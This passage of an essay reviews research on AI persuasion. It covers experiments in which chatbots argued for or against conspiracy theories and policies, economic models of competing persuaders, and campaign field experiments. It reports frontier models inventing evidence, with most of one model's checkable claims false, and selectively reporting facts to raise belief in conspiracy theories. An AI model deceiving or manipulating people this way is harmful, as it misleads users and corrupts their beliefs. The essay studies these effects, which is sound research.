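A stricter test is whether AI moves people further towards the truth than away from it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI model argue either for it or against it. Fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false, so if people could tell good evidence from bad, the AI should have been less persuasive when arguing for the theories than against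 them. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, participants began with an average belief of about 55 out of 100. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6, a difference that could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results.

The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The test was also hard on vigilance because the participants were unsure about their theory and had no firm belief for a claim to clash with. Convinced disbelievers might have been much harder to move.

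Newer models produced a wider range of results. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points when the researchers asked them to argue for the theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Nearly nine in ten of Gemini's checkable claims in those conversations were false, yet belief still rose by 16 points. GPT-5.2's training, rather than the audience's vigilance, protected people from persuasion. The model mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points in conversations that were supposed to raise it.

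In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its power to talk people out of conspiracy theories hardly changed, but its power to talk them into conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to about 4.6, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory instead. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. So falsehoods had made it more persuasive, and participants had not screened them out. Inventing evidence had made no difference in the 2025 study of political issues, probably because most political positions, unlike most conspiracy theories, have plenty of real evidence to support them.

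True claims accounted for most of the remaining effect. Even before the researchers required accuracy, the most accurate quarter of GPT-4o's conversations in favour of conspiracies raised belief by 11.5 points, close to the average for all such conversations. This is the selective reporting that Mercier admits is effective, and a fact-checker would find little in it to correct.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. Before and after the conversation, participants in the final experiment wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of participants willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. When the AI argued for the theory, no model raised the share willing to post in its favour by as much as 9 points. Although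 nobody posted anything, the pattern fits the sceptics' view that people take more care when their reputation is at stake, which is less reassuring about voting because ballots are secret.

### Do people discount a chatbot's motives?

A listener who cannot check a claim can still judge its source. The simplest way to test whether people do this with AI is to tell them that a machine wrote the message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message from GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Nearly everyone in the first group believed the label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points, and the labels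 made no significant difference. Messages labelled as AI-written moved people about one point less than those labelled as human-written, with a plausible range from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more.

Earlier studies had found that people are biased against AI messages. In one experiment, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), participants judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI. Gallegos and colleagues instead measured whether people's own views had changed, which can happen even when people think less of a message because AI wrote it.

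The label was also a weak test of vigilance about motives, because it described the AI as an expert, which is a recommendation, and did not disclose what anyone stood to gain. The shopper who ignored the actor in the toothpaste advertisement needed to know who was paying him, and she would have learned much less from a label saying only "actor".

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, came closer to testing motive. Their participants were Americans who already believed a conspiracy theory, rating it at about 80 out of 100 on average, and the AI argued against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard conversation, by 9.1 when the researchers announced beforehand that the AI would try to change participants' minds, and by 11.9 when they presented the exchange as a debate. Neither of these changes produced a detectably different result from the standard version. When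 the researchers instructed the AI to persuade people without using evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

The comparison was too small to rule out a useful effect of the warning. Each group had about 130 people, except for a larger standard-conversation group, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than about half the original effect. It might well have missed the effect of a warning that removed a third of the AI's influence. The AI also mostly gave good reasons to abandon bad theories, and a sensible listener should accept good reasons even from someone who openly wants to persuade her. A warning would be more valuable to people hearing a misleading case, but the experiment did not test that situation.

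In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026), Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University suggests why people might not be suspicious of chatbots. He starts from the idea that people look for reasons to doubt a claim and let it through if they find none. A person who speaks fluently on a difficult subject has usually studied it, and one who helps patiently usually gives up time she could have spent on something else. A salesman's commission gives the listener a reason to be wary. A chatbot is fluent and patient with almost no effort, and it has no visible stake in the answer, although the company that runs it may have one. Maynard calls such qualities "honest non-signals" because they are real but do not carry the information they would in a person. He adds that people can hand over the checking itself, for example by asking a chatbot whether they should trust a source.

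Maynard says that nobody has directly tested this hypothesis. He presents the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues as showing that AI-written messages beat human-written ones, but those experiments had no human persuaders. The 2026 study did, and it doesn't clearly support him. When the AI was held to human message length and reply speed, it was still fluent and patient but did no better than coached debaters. This doesn't settle the question, because participants didn't know whether they were talking to a machine, and slowing the AI's replies may have removed one of the qualities that disarm people.

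Some evidence also goes against two of Maynard's predictions. He expects people to become more vigilant after a warning that an AI may be trying to mislead them, but the milder announcement in *Just the Facts* had no detectable effect. He also speculates that sophisticated users may be easier to influence because they use AI more and trust their own judgment more. However, in the experiments where AI argued for or against conspiracies, Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade, and better-educated people were slightly harder to persuade. People who said they trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction. If experience makes people warier, vigilance towards chatbots may improve with practice, as Maynard thinks it did with advertising during the twentieth century.

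### Fading, attention and reach

Sceptics can accept all these results and still doubt that they matter much outside an experiment, partly because the effects fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, 2,782 of the participants rated their attitudes again after a median of ten months. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

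Those figures are discouraging for a persuader who needs a large change to last a year, but not for a campaign that talks to voters in the week before an election, since most of its effect would remain on polling day. The 1.9 points that survived came from a single conversation about ten months earlier. If the lasting effects of many conversations added up, ten of them could leave a shift of 19 points, but they might equally overlap so much that the tenth added nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions still to be tested, and the worry about slow changes in what people want depends heavily on the answer.

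The follow-up helps answer the objection that participants in these experiments may just have told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. People who were only being polite probably would not have kept it up for ten months.

Another objection is that participants were paid to engage with the chatbots. The conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long arguing about housing policy with a political party's chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to account for this by separating persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. In survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. The researchers then simulated the cost of reaching voters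 and estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. However, campaigns could expand traditional methods far more easily, and the researchers concluded that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat to democracy.

Chatbots have since become more persuasive relative to advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports two more survey experiments, in which seven leading models shifted attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. The models were considerably better at arguing for the policies than against them. Campaigns still have difficulty getting voters to talk to their chatbots.

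Ben Tappin, who worked on both Hackenburg studies, points out in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that a message's total effect depends on how far it moves each person and how many people see it. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are seldom even ten times as persuasive as average ones. In an invented example, a chatbot that moves 20,000 people by 10 points each has a total effect of 200,000 points, while a dull video that moves five million people by half a point each has a total effect of 2.5 million.

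Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, reach a similar conclusion about politics as a whole. They expect most people to keep following little political news however widely they use AI, and lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult to produce on a large scale. They see more danger in AI that makes propaganda cheaper for groups with few resources, and in governments that build their own version of events into AI systems.

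These arguments about reach are strongest when the persuader has to find an audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, without being paid to. If a chatbot's company wanted to influence its users, it would have the reach of the dull video and perhaps much of the persuasive power of a conversation. Chen and colleagues themselves expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots. The difficulty of interesting people in politics also doesn't protect them in the same way when they shop, because a customer who asks a chatbot which toothpaste to buy already wants advice.

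### Is it a failure to be moved by facts?

Much of this evidence arguably supports Mercier's theory, which expects good arguments to change minds. In these experiments, facts persuaded people more than storytelling, moral appeals or personal tailoring did. In *Just the Facts*, the AI lost about two thirds of its effect when it could not use evidence. People also responded roughly as careful listeners should. Costello and colleagues report, using data from an earlier experiment, that people who described themselves as more open to evidence against their own beliefs changed their minds more, while those who had found previous arguments against their conspiracy theory weak changed their minds less.

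But the participants were responding to apparent facts, whether or not they were true. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, those who named a conspiracy theory began with an average belief in it of about 55 out of 100. They were then randomly assigned to hear the case for or against it, and their average belief ended near 69 or near 43, respectively. Each of them may have weighed the evidence reasonably, but the result still depended on who chose that evidence.

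The number of claims presents a similar problem. Suppose a listener thinks a policy is as likely to be good as bad, and treats each fact in its favour as slight evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.05. After 12 facts she will be 64% sure that the policy is good, and after 37 she will be 86% sure. These figures are invented, but her reasoning would be sound if the facts were a random sample. A chatbot instructed to support the policy picks only the helpful ones, however, like the manufacturer that published only its five good trials, and could probably have found 37 facts against the policy just as quickly. It is hard for a listener to allow for this selection while taking in one 300-word message after another.

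Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say why extra claims were persuasive. Each may have added a little weight, or a longer list may have been more likely to include the one point that mattered to a particular person. People may also have taken the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, which would be a failure of vigilance, though the other explanations need not involve one. Slowing the AI down does not settle the question, because participants then read fewer claims and also had a minute and a half between messages to think of objections. About 14% of the unrestricted AI's effect lasted, compared with about 5% of the human persuaders' effect. Psychologists have found that opinions formed with little thought tend not to last, so this is some evidence that participants thought about what they read rather than being rushed into agreeing. But so little of either effect remained that the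 comparison is imprecise.

The same openness lets people recover. In the experiments where an AI argued for conspiracy theories, the AI told participants in a second conversation that the first had misled them, and went through the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to almost 6 points below where it started. But the correction came within minutes, it began with an admission, and nobody argued back. A voter who has heard a misleading case from one party will usually have to wait for the other party to answer it, and she knows that the other party wants her vote too.

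## When should opposing persuaders cancel out, according to theory?

Sceptics expect an opposing persuader to undo most of the first one's effect. But "cancel out" can mean that the average opinion does not move, that no individual's opinion moves, or that people end up better informed than a single persuader would have left them. These outcomes do not always occur together. Economists have mostly studied the third, and have worked out fairly exactly when competition between persuaders leaves the public better or worse informed.

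### The arithmetic of net effects

Suppose everyone rates a policy at 50 out of 100. One campaign raises the rating of anyone who hears it by 10 points, and an opposing campaign lowers it by 10. If everyone hears both, everyone ends at 50. If half the public hears only the first campaign and the other half hears only the second, half end at 60 and half at 40. A poll that reported only the average would show no change, even though the two halves are now 20 points apart.

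Campaigns usually differ in strength and in reach, which multiply together to give each one's average effect on the public. If one side moves people by 12 points and reaches 70% of them, while the other moves people by 10 points and reaches 40%, then

Net effect = (0.7 × 12) − (0.4 × 10) = 8.4 − 4.0 = 4.4 percentage points

The opposition undoes a little under half of what the first side would have achieved alone. The 4.4-point shift is an average, and hardly anyone's opinion moves by that amount. If hearing one campaign makes a person neither more nor less likely to hear the other, 28% of the public hears both and moves up by 2 points. Another 42% hears only the first and moves up by 12, 12% hears only the second and moves down by 10, and the rest hear neither.

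An imbalance between two campaigns remains even if both get a better tool. If AI made each campaign twice as persuasive without changing its reach, the net effect would double to 8.8 points. The sceptics' argument therefore requires opposing campaigns for which strength multiplied by reach is nearly equal.

Opposing campaigns can change an election even if they leave average opinion unchanged, because the result depends on how many people fall on each side of a threshold. Suppose everyone rates a proposal at 45 and votes for it only if their rating is above 50, so nobody supports it. Two equally strong opposing campaigns then reach separate halves of the public, moving one half to 55 and the other to 35. The average is still 45, but the proposal now has half the vote. Some persuaders may want a divided public. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that can pay to change what the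 public wants. Whenever the elite intervenes, it either pushes opinion towards two opposed camps or leaves the division as it was, and cheaper persuasion speeds up this process.

All these calculations assume that the campaigns' effects add up. The second campaign is assumed to move a person just as far whether or not she has heard the first, and the order is assumed not to matter. The calculations also assume that the people a campaign reaches are no easier to persuade than the people it misses, and that they don't pass the message on.

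The first of these assumptions fails under Bayes' rule, because evidence multiplies a person's odds rather than adding a fixed number of percentage points. Someone who is 80% sure of a claim has odds of 4:1. A fact that doubles her odds takes her to 89%, and a fact that halves them takes her to 67%. If she hears both, she is back at 80%. But if half of a large group hears the first fact and half hears the second, the group's average falls from 80% to about 78%. So equally strong opposing evidence cancels exactly for a person who hears both sides, but only roughly across an audience in which each person hears one. Testing whether real people behave this way requires experiments that let them hear both sides.

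### Why staying put can be a bad result

The toothpaste manufacturer that ran ten trials and published only the five good ones left the shopper 78% sure that its product repairs enamel. If a rival publishes the five bad ones, the two persuaders cancel out and she goes back to 10%, the correct estimate given all ten trials.

If eight of the ten trials are favourable, the manufacturer publishes those eight and the rival publishes the other two. The shopper's odds double eight times and halve twice, going from 1:9 to 64:9, so she becomes 88% sure that the product works. The persuaders have not cancelled out, and she is better off because 88% is what all the evidence supports. In a worse market, both firms might ignore the trials and pay for equally convincing but invented testimonials. These would cancel out exactly, leaving her at 10% and unaware of the trial evidence in the product's favour.

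If rival parties' messages merely cancel each other out, the public will not vote out a bad government, just as a voter who ignores every report of corruption will not. For the sceptics' argument to hold, competition must prevent persuaders from steering people while still letting people learn, which is harder than keeping opinion unchanged.

### Rivals who can prove what they say

The classic argument that competition informs people comes from the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, who in 1986 studied persuaders who can hide facts but cannot fake them. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise their result: if, whatever the truth happens to be, some persuader wants it known, then the listener always learns it. The fluoride toothpaste and its rival show how this works:

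1. Fluoride either prevents cavities or does not. Both firms know which, and either could prove it.
2. If fluoride works, the firm that sells it gains by proving so.
3. If it does not work, the rival gains by proving that.
4. The shopper therefore learns the truth in both cases, although neither firm cares whether she does.

With only one firm in the market, a shopper has to interpret its silence about its trials. A wary shopper would reason that a firm with good results would have published them, so silence means bad results. A less wary one would miss this and might buy a useless product. A competitor with access to the bad trials can publish them even if the manufacturer leaves them out, so the shopper no longer has to work this out herself. This is encouraging because selective publication was the trick that vigilance handled worst.

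Rivalry can also motivate people to look for evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a 1999 result by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole about a decision maker who must hire people to gather evidence and cannot see how hard they work. Two advocates with opposed interests serve her better than one neutral investigator, because she either learns more from them or pays less for what she learns.

### How competition can leave people knowing less

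Gentzkow and Kamenica begin their paper with a counterexample. Two companies each sell a drug, and each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and choose at random if the two look the same. The other half buy a drug only if its chance of working well is above 50%. Each company can either say nothing or publish a test that tells each patient whether its drug will work well for her. The table shows the share of all patients who buy a company's drug.

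| | Rival says nothing | Rival publishes its test |
|---|---|---|
| Company says nothing | 25% | 40% |
| Company publishes its test | 20% | 34% |

If neither company publishes, the cautious half of patients buys nothing and the companies split the other half, getting 25% of all patients each. If only one publishes, it gets the 20% of patients for whom its drug works well. To the other 80%, the untested drug looks better than one that has just failed, so the other company gets the less cautious half of them, or 40% of all patients.

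Each company sells more by saying nothing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore say nothing and end up with 25% each, when they could have had 34%. If they had colluded to maximise their joint sales, they would have published both tests, so in this case competition leaves patients less informed than collusion would.

If each company can test the other's drug, each gains by exposing its rival's failures, and full information becomes a stable outcome. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this with a condition they call "Blackwell-connected", after the statistician David Blackwell. It holds if, whatever the others have revealed, any one persuader could bring the public to any better-informed position that all of them could reach together, so no persuader has evidence that its rivals cannot match. They prove that when the condition holds, competition never leaves the public less informed than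 collusion would, whatever the persuaders want. When it fails, there are always some combinations of persuaders' interests for which competition leaves the public less informed than collusion would.

The proof is by contradiction. If colluding persuaders revealed more than competing ones, at least one of them would have to prefer the outcome with more information, since otherwise they would not have agreed on it. But under the condition, that persuader could have released the extra information alone and would already have done so, which means the competing persuaders could not have settled on revealing less.

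This guarantee is weaker than Milgrom and Roberts's because it compares competition with collusion. If every persuader would rather the public knew nothing, the public can still end up knowing nothing, even in a well-connected market. What the public learns may also be different from what a cartel would have told it, and less useful for the decision it faces.

The condition can also fail in news reporting. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, two news firms can either publish at once or investigate first, and three in four firms have poor reporters. Good reporters finish investigating sooner, so a firm that investigates shows readers how good its reporters are. A firm that rushes while its rival investigates will therefore usually look like the better one. Unless both firms care enough about informing the public, at least one rushes. If both rush, their combined reporting is a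 third as precise as if both had investigated.

### What an extra persuader can do

A companion paper, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), gives a more optimistic result, that more competition tends to produce more information when persuaders can run any test they like, including tests that build on one another's. Li and Norman (2018) reply in *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders* with examples in which adding a persuader reduces the information revealed. This can happen if persuaders cannot tie their tests to one another's in every possible way, if they speak in turn, or if they choose their strategies partly at random.

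The most familiar of these is speaking in turn, since companies respond to each other's advertisements and political parties respond to each other's claims. Suppose a firm that sells fluoride toothpaste could publish a test showing that its product prevents cavities. Its rival could reply with a test showing that both firms' toothpastes wear down enamel, the fluoride one slightly more. The second test hurts both firms, so the rival will publish it only if it has already lost customers because of the first test. The fluoride firm would most like the public to see only the cavity test, but it would rather publish nothing than have both tests published. It expects the rival to reply, so it publishes nothing. If shoppers infer nothing from its silence, they learn about neither cavities nor enamel, whereas without the rival they would at least have learned about cavities.

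In *Sequential Persuasion* (2019), Li and Norman show that adding a persuader who speaks before all the others never makes the outcome less informative, but adding one who speaks later sometimes does. They also find that any outcome a sequence of persuaders can reach could be reached with only the first revealing anything, because the first speaker anticipates what the rest would do. A silent rival may therefore be the reason the first speaker was frank or the reason she was evasive, and an observer could not tell which by counting how often each side speaks.

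Competing persuaders may also disclose less when disclosure costs money. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, start from the fact that people who disagree each expect good evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. If Ann is 80% sure of a claim and Bob is 20% sure, Ann thinks a conclusive test has an 80% chance of convincing Bob completely, so she expects his belief to average 80% afterwards. Bob expects the same test to bring Ann's belief down to an average of 20%. A persuader who has to pay to disclose his evidence may therefore withhold it and rely on his rival's evidence to persuade the listener. If both do this, the listener can end up with less evidence than one persuader would have given her. AI should ease this problem when the cost is in writing up evidence and sending it out, but it will help less when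 the cost is in running a clinical trial.

In all these models a persuader can withhold information but cannot make somebody else's message less informative. Kwiek (2025), in *Babel*, drops that assumption by studying a listener who cannot tell who said what, as with anonymous accounts, bots and AI-driven news aggregators. For example, a voter might think a politician is equally likely to be corrupt or honest. A careful newspaper calls him corrupt with 90% probability if he is and 10% if he is not, so a report of corruption that she knows came from the newspaper makes her 90% sure. Another source tosses a coin to decide whether to call him corrupt or honest. If half of all messages come from the coin-tosser and she cannot tell which, a report of corruption makes her only 70% sure. If nine in ten do, it makes her only 54% sure, so the newspaper is almost useless to her even though it is as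 accurate as before.

Kwiek finds that opposing persuaders can leave voters less informed when voters cannot tell which side the evidence comes from. If one group wants a politician re-elected and another wants him out of politics permanently, even a small second group reduces what voters learn. As the groups' interests become exactly opposed, voters may learn nothing. Kwiek contrasts this with Ravindran and Cui's finding that persuaders with exactly opposed interests will, under some conditions, reveal everything when their evidence stays separate and voters know who supplied it.

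### Does AI persuasion meet these assumptions?

"Provable claims" means that a persuader may keep quiet about a fact but cannot fake one. Conversations with chatbots do not meet this assumption, because participants in the experiments could barely tell accurate partners from inaccurate ones, and several leading models invented evidence when the researchers allowed it. If the fluoride firm's chatbot always says that fluoride works and the rival's chatbot always denies it, regardless of the truth, the shopper should ignore both, so they cancel out and she learns nothing.

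However, a rival with time and its own AI may find it easy to check a claim that she cannot check during a conversation. The assumption then holds in a weaker form, as long as she hears the correction and has some reason to trust it more than the original claim.

The models also assume that the listener hears every persuader, understands everything they say without effort and knows who is speaking. Gentzkow and Kamenica explicitly rule out persuaders who drown out their rivals with useless messages. A person who asks one chatbot for advice hears only one persuader, which can make dozens of factual claims in a single conversation. Those claims are hard to weigh without a second conversation making the opposite case. Two chatbots that give much the same answer also amount to less than two sources. But anyone who wants the other side's best arguments can now get them in seconds, so AI makes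 this assumption more realistic mainly for people who ask to hear both sides.

"Opposed interests" means that, whatever the truth is, somebody gains when the listener learns it. Two parties competing for the same seat usually meet this assumption for facts that damage one of them, though they may both prefer silence about a fact that damages both. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) relaxes the assumption for a user with several AI systems to choose from. It requires only that some weighted mix of the systems' aims comes close to hers, even if no single system shares them. For example, if she cares equally about price and health, and one assistant aims only for a good price and another only for good health, an equal mix of the two matches her aims exactly. If she also cares about her privacy, and both assistants favor her giving it up, no mix of the two will match her aims.

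Rivals can supply what a persuader leaves out only if they have access to the evidence, which depends on the subject. Anybody can look up public statistics on housing, so a party's chatbot can usually fill in what its opponent's chatbot omitted. AI companies can also test one another's public chatbots, which puts them in a better position than drug companies that can test only their own drugs. But a company's records of how its product affects users are much more like the drug companies' private tests, because rivals cannot see them.

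### Does argument favour the truth?

Most of the arithmetic so far has ignored which side is right. Let a true message move the average listener by t points and a false one by f points, and let the two sides reach A and B people. The net movement towards the truth is proportional to

(t × A) − (f × B)

If effects add up, the true side prevails as long as B is less than t/f times A. The false side therefore has to reach t/f times as many people as the true side to draw level, which is three times as many if t/f is 3. If t/f is 1, the side with the larger audience wins.

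The argument for a high ratio is old and fairly intuitive. A true claim has more evidence behind it, its defenders don't have to keep invented details consistent, and a listener who raises an objection is more likely to get a good answer. If people also respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, making arguments easier to produce should favor true claims, because the side with the better case can present it to everyone.

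Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with science, logic and probability questions that have a correct answer. In the last of four experiments, participants discussed questions with an adviser, either another participant or GPT-5, and the researchers chose which answer the adviser would argue for. In the final conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was right half the time. Participants were on average 90% sure of their own answers. The table shows the results beside those of Costello and colleagues, whose AI argued for or against conspiracy theories that were nearly all false. Jones and colleagues counted how many people the adviser won over, while Costello and colleagues measured how many points belief moved, so only the ratios can be compared, and only loosely.

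| Persuader | Arguing for the truth | Arguing against it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers (Jones and colleagues) | 65% won over | 33% won over | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 (Jones and colleagues) | 78% won over | 63% won over | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o without safeguards (Costello and colleagues) | 12.1 points | 13.6 points | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate (Costello and colleagues) | 11.0 points | 4.6 points | 2.4 |

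On these figures, a human campaign for a falsehood would need about twice the audience of its opponents, while an AI campaign free to invent evidence would not need a larger one. The differences between the true and false sides in the second and third rows could be due to chance, as could the difference between humans and GPT-5 in how much the truth helped them.

People seem to be bad at arguing for a false answer when they believe it is false, which may explain some of the truth's advantage. When the researchers made human persuaders argue against the answer they had given earlier, the persuaders won over 74% of listeners if the new answer was true and only 26% if it was false. When people defended their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. If this weakness has limited dishonest persuasion, a campaign that uses AI to make its arguments may largely avoid that limit.

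Discussion itself may give true answers an advantage. In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants talked with an AI and others saw only a line stating which answer it recommended. Among those who never learned whether they had been right, the one-line recommendations worked no better when true (25%) than when false (32%). In conversation, true answers won 81% of the time and false ones 48%. The researchers suggest that talking a question through exposes the strengths of the correct answer. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because each assistant in these conversations was always right or always wrong, and the true side had no detectable lead in participants' first conversation.

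The opposing view is that success in argument depends on skill and resources, and that having the truth on one's side is only one advantage among several. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, gives a mathematical reason for this view. He treats persuasion as choosing which true facts to mention so that a listener's belief in some claim rises above a chosen level. The choice is difficult because one fact can change what another implies. A suspect's fingerprints at the scene of a burglary suggest guilt until one learns that he works there. With 30 facts there are about a billion possible selections, and each further fact doubles the number.

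Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed selection is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A listener can easily see that the facts in front of her support a conclusion, but even if every fact is public, it is hard for her to find the different selection that would have supported the opposite conclusion. This makes persuasion laborious for people and gives an advantage to whoever can search more selections, whether or not the conclusion is true. The proof concerns the hardest cases, though. Wojtowicz notes that picking out favourable results is sometimes trivial, as it was for the toothpaste manufacturer, and then a rival can pick out the unfavourable ones just as easily.

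Accurate persuaders might still prevail in the long run if people learned which sources had misled them. Jones and colleagues found that people do learn this, but only when they are told the right answers. In the third experiment, each participant had four conversations with an AI that was either always right or always wrong, then a fifth in which it argued against a correct answer that the participant was very sure of. Among participants who had seen the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded 21%, and the AI that had always been right persuaded 67%. Among those who had not, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded 48% and the other 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

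Buyers usually get this kind of feedback sooner than voters do, so competition, like vigilance, should work better in markets than in elections. The 67% also suggests a risk: a source that has earned people's trust by being right can use that trust to mislead them, and a less trusted rival will find it hard to object.

When persuaders compete to shape preferences, neither makes a claim that the other could disprove. If a rival makes the shopper care more about taste, the fluoride firm can only try to counter that influence, perhaps by making her care more about her teeth. The result depends on whose persuasion is stronger and reaches her more often. The opposing influence protects her only while someone profits from providing it.

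## Do opposing persuaders cancel out in practice?

Every candidate in an election has an opponent with a reason to counter their persuasion, so opposing influences should cancel out more reliably in elections than almost anywhere else. Political scientists have run many experiments on campaign persuasion, in which they randomly choose voters to receive a canvasser's visit, a phone call or an advertisement, then compare them with voters who received nothing. The effects are usually tiny, as sceptics expect, but it is much harder to tell whether competition between rivals is the reason.

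### What one more visit or advertisement does

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, reviewed 40 field experiments on American campaigns and ran nine more, which increased the evidence on personal contact about tenfold. In both sets, the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

A summary by the teaching site PoliSciData lists two exceptions. Persuasion sometimes worked when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. It also worked when campaigns contacted people long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but that effect tended to fade.

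Even when campaigning has no effect on average, a skilled campaign may be able to persuade some voters. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, describe how the canvassing organisation Working America ran early experiments to learn which voters responded to it. Those voters remained persuadable until election day. In one state, targeting them produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition.

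Political advertisements shift attitudes slightly. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 campaign advertisements during the 2016 presidential race. In each of 29 weeks, they showed some members of a national sample one or two current advertisements and showed the rest one for car insurance. Across 59 experiments with 34,000 people, an advertisement moved the target candidate's favourability by an average of 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Favourability is an attitude. Vote intention, which is closer to a preference, moved by 0.7 percentage points, but that could be due to chance.

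A small average might conceal large effects in opposite directions, so Coppock and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans, attacks with promotions, and candidates' advertisements with those of outside groups. They found little variation. (A later note, *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, corrects eight errors in the paper, none of which affects its conclusions.)

In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Tappin, Slezak and colleagues analysed a larger archive of experiments that campaigns had run for themselves in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The advertisements differed in persuasiveness by small but meaningful amounts, so a campaign that tests its advertisements and airs the best may gain an advantage over an opponent that relies on instinct.

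### Why a small effect fits both safeguards

Imagine two towns in which one more advertisement moves the average voter by 0.2 points. In the first town, voters ignore advertisements. In the second, the same advertisement would move someone who knew nothing about the race by five points, but everyone has already heard the opponent's answer to it. An experiment would produce the same result in both towns. But if the opponent ran out of money, only voters in the second town would become much easier to persuade.

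If the effects of messages simply add up, the experiments mostly measure people's resistance to persuasion. People who see the political advertisement and people who see one for car insurance have lived through the same campaign, so the opponent's messages affect both groups equally and don't change the difference between them. That difference is the effect of a single message, and it is small. Rivals can explain the small effect only if messages interact, for example if an opponent's reply has already made voters doubt the advertisement's claim.

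Coppock and colleagues found that advertisements' effects on favourability were almost the same in battleground states as elsewhere, differing by 0.008 points on the five-point scale. People in battleground states, where either party might win, see far more advertisements, so the effects should have been smaller there if rivals' messages were weakening each one. The researchers suggest that an advertisement's effect may not depend on how many others people have seen.

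The result for vote intention is less clear. The estimated effect was 1.7 percentage points lower in battleground states than in other states, with a plausible range from 3.7 points lower to 0.3 points higher. People in the other states were also following the national campaign in the news, so both groups had been exposed to rival messages.

Messages sent long before an election face little competition, and their effects disappear as the campaign fills up with other messages. Competition may be the cause, but people also forget things that nobody has contradicted, so the fading also doesn't settle whether opposing persuaders cancel out.

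The effect of one extra advertisement doesn't show what a whole campaign achieves. Candidates aired hundreds of thousands of advertisements in 2016, and Coppock and colleagues point out that the total effect could be large if each one added a little. A party that stopped advertising while its opponent continued might lose badly, even though each advertisement seems to do little. To find out what effect rival persuaders have, researchers have to control whether people hear them.

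### Hearing both sides, together or weeks apart

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman did this in two sets of experiments. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), they asked people about a plan to manage urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Some participants read arguments from one side, and others from both. On the rally, one side could appeal to free speech and the other to public safety.

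In Chong and Druckman's study, strong arguments on opposite sides tended to offset each other. The quality of an argument mattered more than how often participants encountered it, and a weak argument could backfire when it faced a strong one. This is encouraging for the sceptics, because it suggests that a side can't make up for a weak argument just by repeating it. It also means that competition doesn't automatically return people to their original views. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition changes the effects of framing but doesn't eliminate them.

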